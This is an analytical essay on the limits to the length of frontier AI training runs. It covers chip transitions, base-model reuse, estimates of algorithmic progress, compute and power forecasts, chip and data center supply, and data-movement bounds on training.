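Moving a model to new chips has drawbacks even if the training method stays the same. A new generation typically has more memory, faster connections and support for less precise number formats. These change the size and shape of model that runs most efficiently, so a model designed for the old chips will leave part of the new ones unused. Lower precision can also make training unstable. Going back to a saved copy doesn't always help, because the cause can occur thousands of steps before the failure.

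A commenter on the forum version of the 2022 article sensibly distinguished gradual progress, which favors long runs, from sudden advances, which end them abruptly. If chips stay broadly similar and progress comes mostly from better data, a developer could keep upgrading one model more or less indefinitely, and a saving of perhaps a third wouldn't justify starting over. A new architecture, or chips built for a very different kind of arithmetic, would justify it, and the new run would also include all the other improvements that had accumulated.

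Something similar may have happened at the frontier. The EleutherAI members said that OpenAI changed chips partway through training GPT-4 and that this made the run longer. They don't work at OpenAI, so this is weak evidence.

### Many models from one base

Repeated post-training makes it hard to say when a training run ends. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. According to the article, the gains in OpenAI's models over 18 months came from post-training alone, mainly from more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

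OpenAI also seems to have continued the original text-prediction training. Kourabi and Patel attribute its models' later knowledge cutoffs to "mid-training", a further round of this training on the same model. Meta used a trillion tokens for mid-training in one recent model, and Kourabi and Patel expect OpenAI to use five to ten times as many. Llama 2-70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens in total, so mid-training on that scale would be a large run in its own right.

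If all the stages count as one run, it lasted well over 18 months, longer than every limit that includes algorithmic progress, even the 16.8 months for perfect upgrading. If each stage is a separate run, none of them had to be unusually long. Separate runs seem the better description for testing the 2022 argument, which is about tying up chips and a training method until a deadline. OpenAI could use its chips for something else between stages and change the method at each new stage. But it couldn't easily change the base model's architecture, and it kept whatever the original pretraining had got right or wrong.

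Reusing a base model was attractive because post-training had become unusually productive. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning techniques introduced around September 2024 let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, although the reduction varies by task. A developer that already had a good base model could therefore get a much better model without another long pretraining run. Epoch expected this advantage to be temporary, because post-training had started at about 1% of pretraining compute and was growing very fast. Once post-training makes up a large share of the total, tripling it takes nearly as much compute as tripling the whole run.

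Kourabi and Patel say that while OpenAI stayed on GPT-4o, Anthropic, xAI and especially Google got significant gains from larger pretraining runs. They estimate that Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably under 5% of its pretraining compute, and that the current figure for Alibaba's Qwen models is around 5%. For those models, the length of the pretraining run still determines most of the compute. They write that by January 2026 OpenAI had fixed the pretraining problems that had kept it on GPT-4o.

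Treating GPT-4o and GPT-5 as separate runs works less well for estimating compute, because GPT-5's abilities depend on the compute that went into GPT-4o as well as on everything OpenAI added. Epoch AI also notes that when a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it isn't clear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger. Epoch's 1.2x trend in run length leaves out fine-tuned models, so a developer could train the same base model for years without this appearing in the trend.

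## What a limit on run length does to compute forecasts

The error in a forecast that extrapolates total training compute depends on when runs stop getting longer. In 2025, Emberson and Edelman of Epoch AI estimated the maximum run length for frontier language models and the date when the trend in run length would reach it.

| Quantity | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 3x a year | 2x to 6x |
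| Price-performance | 1.35x a year | 1.25x to 1.47x |
| Growth in run length | 1.4x a year | 1.3x to 1.5x |
| Longest sensible run | 8.6 months | 6.1 to 14.2 months |
| Crossover date | May 2027 | August 2025 to September 2029 |

The limit counts better chips and better algorithms, so it is 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) years.

The intervals come from resampling, as in the decomposition of compute growth. Emberson and Edelman resampled the 38 models to get a spread of trend lines, and used the uncertainty in the other inputs to get a spread of limits. They then repeatedly paired a random line with a random limit and calculated when the two met. The interval for the crossover date runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those dates. It accounts for noise in the data, but not for the possibility that runs stopped lengthening in 2023, because every sampled trend line is still exponential.

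Emberson and Edelman left out rising budgets because developers can add chips mid-run, which is only safe if the algorithm can change too. Epoch AI puts growth in training costs at 3.5x a year, and dividing by 1.4x for longer runs leaves about 2.5x for hardware budgets. With that rate and the 2025 inputs, the corrected equation gives a limit of 6.8 months. The fitted trend would have reached 6.8 months around September 2026. (Neither figure is Epoch's.)

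The crossover date also depends on where the trend starts. The fitted line grows 1.4x a year and reaches 8.6 months in May 2027, which implies a run of about 120 days in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. Epoch's database lists Grok 3's training run at 90 days. If runs grew at the same rate from 90 days, they would reach 8.6 months in about April 2028, almost a year later.

Even the 90-day figure for Grok 3 is uncertain. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI's power needs by EPRI (the Electric Power Research Institute) and Epoch AI, says that xAI may have trained the model for around 120 days, because the cluster came online in early September and pretraining finished in early January. That is close to the longest that pretraining could have lasted on that cluster. Starting from 120 days instead of 90 shifts the crossover by ten months, to June 2027.

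### How fast algorithms improve

Newer data on chips change the limit very little. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.49x more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 1.36x to 1.66x. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Combined with algorithmic progress of 3x a year, the 1.49x rate gives a limit of 8.0 months, and the 90% interval gives a range of 7.5 to 8.5 months.

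Algorithmic progress matters much more. The limit is 11 months if algorithms improve 2x a year and 5.5 months if they improve 6x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same range, from a 2024 study, but more recent estimates fall well outside it. The limits in this table combine each published rate with an improvement of 1.49x a year for chips.

| Estimate | Progress per year | What it counts | Limit |
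|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | about 1.3x | The core learning algorithm, since 2018 | 18 months |
| Gundlach | 1.6x | Training a small model of fixed size on fixed data | 14 months |
| Gundlach | about 2.2x | The same, plus better data and better use of it | 10 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 input | 3x | Compute needed for a given performance | 8 months |
| Ho | 10x | All training, including post-training | 4.4 months |
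| MIRI | about 60x | Catching up with a level another model has reached | 2.7 months |

Anson Ho's 10x is a best guess, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The estimates Ho collected for pretraining range from 1.1x to 300x a year. They all start from lists of released models, for which outsiders often don't know the training compute, and some fit a trend to a handful of points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found reductions of 2x to 400x by direct comparison, with a median of around 10x, but calls this method quite unreliable.

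A more basic dispute is whether these trends measure new methods at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested older and newer methods by training small models. Most of the gain came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. The switch to the Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the gain, measured in logarithms, at 2023 levels of compute.

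So part of what looks like steady invention may come from using the same few inventions at a larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that measured progress would have been much smaller without growing compute. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the result for frontier models is extrapolated from there to 10²³ FLOP, which is a serious weakness.

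Steven Byrnes, who isn't a specialist in training language models, goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He argues that improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and that rebalancing, have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. He counts better data separately. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) has more direct evidence, from a public contest to train a small model to a fixed accuracy on eight chips as fast as possible. The method behind every record is published, but some of the tricks probably don't work for large models.

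The highest figure, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, differs from the others because it is based on the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given capability. A developer that is behind can catch up with less compute by training on the output of stronger models. The developer with the strongest model mostly can't do this.

The limit on run length depends on how much a developer gains by starting later, counting only improvements that it can't add after the run starts. Post-training comes at the end, so a developer can use the latest post-training methods however early it started. Gains from scale require more compute, which waiting doesn't provide unless the budget grows too. Excluding both lowers Ho's 10x, probably to around 2x or 3x, which means a limit of 8 to 11 months. Better data is harder to classify, since a developer can change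 the data during a run but can't undo what the model has already learned from the old data.

If scale explains much of the measured progress, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow that progress. The limit on run length would then rise somewhat, just as it began to constrain training runs.

### What a forecast loses

If training compute grows 5x a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, everything else contributes 5/1.4, or about 3.6x. If runs stopped getting longer, compute after three years would be about 46 times its starting level instead of 125 times, or 2.7 times lower. It would reach the 125-fold level about nine and a half months later.

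The gap widens over longer periods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest models could use roughly 3,000 times more compute by 2030 if compute keeps growing 5x a year for five years. If longer runs supplied 1.4x of that growth each year, they would contribute a factor of 5.4 over the five years, lengthening from 90 days to 16 months. If runs stopped lengthening at 8 months, they would contribute a factor of only 2.7, and total compute would grow about 1,500 times instead of 3,000.

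This calculation assumes that longer runs still contribute 1.4x a year, but the plateau in run length between GPT-4 and Grok 3 suggests they may not. If recent growth already comes entirely from chips, dividing it by 1.4 makes the forecast too low. The 3.6x figure is therefore best treated as a low case.

### More chips instead of more time

Developers could also respond to a limit by adding chips faster. To sustain 5x growth without longer runs, they would have to increase the compute they use per day by 5x a year instead of 3.6x.

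The supply of chips is growing more slowly than either. Juniewicz and You of Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. The largest run would therefore need a larger share of the world's new chips each year, 1.4 times the previous year's share at 3.6x growth and double at 5x.

Developers could get part of that increase by shifting compute from other research and development to final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. From stock market filings, they estimate shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. If OpenAI raised its share to half, its final runs would get 5.2 times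 as much compute. That would cover about four and a half years of growth from 2024 if the required increase were 1.4 times a year, but less than two and a half years if compute had to double every year.

Final runs probably have less room to grow at the expense of experiments than Denain and Wu's spending figures suggest. They usually get more operations out of each dollar than experiments do, so their share of computation is already higher than their share of spending. Developers also use experiments to learn what to train, so a company that cut them to make room for a bigger final run might end up with a worse model.

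A leading developer can also outbid others for chips. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. With chip performance per dollar growing 1.49x a year, the compute they buy would grow about 6x and 4.5x a year. That is enough to keep final runs near the 5x trend without changing their share of each company's compute. But this spending also pays for serving customers, and two companies can't grow faster than the chip supply forever.

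A training run also needs data centers large enough to hold its chips. The capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, or about 3.3x a year. The current leader, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Running all of it for 90 days at 40% utilization would give 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about nine times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would reach that size in late 2026. One site could therefore keep up with the trend without longer runs if its owner used the whole site for one model, but the owner shares it with other companies, including Anthropic.

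Later sites look less likely to keep up with growth of 3.6x a year. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, 2.5 times as many as Colossus 2 about fourteen months earlier, but that growth rate would require 4.4 times as many. Developers could train one model across several sites, but Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. A developer that expects to reach the limit in 2027 should therefore have ordered the extra capacity in 2025.

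### Run length in published forecasts

Some forecasts treat run length separately. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 report by Epoch AI, examined whether power, chips, data or communication delays would stop compute from growing 4x a year. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the tightest constraint. It assumed runs of two to nine months and treated runs of more than a year as unlikely.

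Longer runs substantially lower the report's power estimate. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times as large as the Llama 3.1-405B run, which needed 27 megawatts. The report projected that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that less precise arithmetic would double that efficiency, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Without the longer runs, the same calculation gives about 17 gigawatts, well above the 1 to 5 gigawatts that the report gave as the likely range for a single campus.

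The report's simulation uses a positive correlation of 0.5 between run length and growth in power and chip production. The stated reason is that developers short of power or chips will train for longer, but that implies a negative correlation. The simulation therefore tends to combine long runs with plentiful power and chips, which widens the range of its forecasts at both ends.

EPRI and Epoch AI built their 2025 power forecast around a slowdown in run length. Its basic formula is

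growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

They assumed that compute would keep growing 4.2x a year, that energy efficiency would improve 33–52% a year, and that run length would grow only 10–20% a year, down from 25–50%. At 15%, runs would last about 200 days by 2030, still below the 8.6-month limit. They expected run length to grow more slowly mainly because AI companies were releasing competing models every couple of months and didn't want to fall behind.

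When run length grows more slowly, developers need more chips running at once, so peak power rises faster. The central forecast is that peak power will grow 2.6x a year, compared with 2.2x historically. Over five years, that difference more than doubles the power needed. Epoch AI's summary gives 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs in 2030. If runs stopped getting longer, the formula would give power growth of 2.8x to 3.2x a year.

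The forecast holds growth in compute fixed, as EPRI acknowledges. Developers might instead accept less compute, in which case power needn't grow any faster than before, so the study also extrapolates the historical 2.2x growth in power. A forecaster who lowers compute growth because of the limit should not also raise power growth for the same reason, since the two adjustments assume different responses by developers.

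### Why chips can't replace time without limit

Even with unlimited chips and power, some of the work in a training run has to happen in sequence. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text and then updates its parameters, and the next step can't begin until the update is done. Within a step, the data must also pass through the model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards.

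Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, turned this into a limit on compute. Suppose a model has N parameters and n layers, trains on 20 tokens per parameter (a common rule for using compute well), and processes B tokens per step. It then needs 20N/B steps. Each layer requires two matrix multiplications in each direction, so a step takes at least 4nτ, where τ is the shortest possible time for one multiplication and the communication that goes with it. If the run lasts a time t, then

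N ≤ B t / (80 n τ)

The largest possible model is therefore proportional to run length. Training compute is six operations per parameter per token, or 120N², so the largest possible compute is proportional to the square of run length. A nine-month run can train a model three times as large as a three-month run can, on three times as much data, using nine times the compute.

With batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, a three-month run can train a model of up to about 440 trillion parameters, using about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. A nine-month run could use about 2 × 10³² FLOP, and adding chips wouldn't raise either limit.

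Compute rises with the square of run length t only if, as models get larger, batch size B and the number of layers n grow at about the same rate, so that B/n stays constant. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect this, but not confidently. If batch size stayed fixed while the number of layers grew with the cube root of the parameter count N, compute would rise with t to the power of 1.5, and a nine-month run could use only about five times as much compute as a three-month run.

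This limit is about 40,000 times the compute of Grok 4, and reaching it would take more than six years if training compute grew 5x a year. Developers would probably run out of money first, because even 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

Adding chips becomes a poor substitute for running longer much sooner. Spreading a run over more chips means moving more data for each operation, and eventually the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that for three-month runs on H100 chips, this starts to matter at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. That is 40 times the compute of Grok 4. At 5x growth a year, training runs would reach that level in late 2027, not long after Epoch's central date for the crossover. This threshold also rises with the square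 of run length, so a nine-month run could reach about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP before utilization fell that far.

Beyond the threshold, adding chips still increases training compute, but less than proportionally. In a typical case, utilization falls inversely with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so making up for a run 1.4 times shorter would take 1.6 to 1.7 times as many chips. Lengthening a run does not lower utilization. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes extending a run as relatively easy, but notes that runs rarely exceed six months in practice.

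Faster connections between chips could raise the threshold, and larger batches could raise it much further. Beyond a certain batch size, extra data stops improving each step, and researchers disagree about how quickly that size rises as models get larger. Under the most favorable published estimate that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tried, the threshold for a three-month run rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. They consider that estimate rather optimistic, and suspect that developers are keeping better evidence secret.
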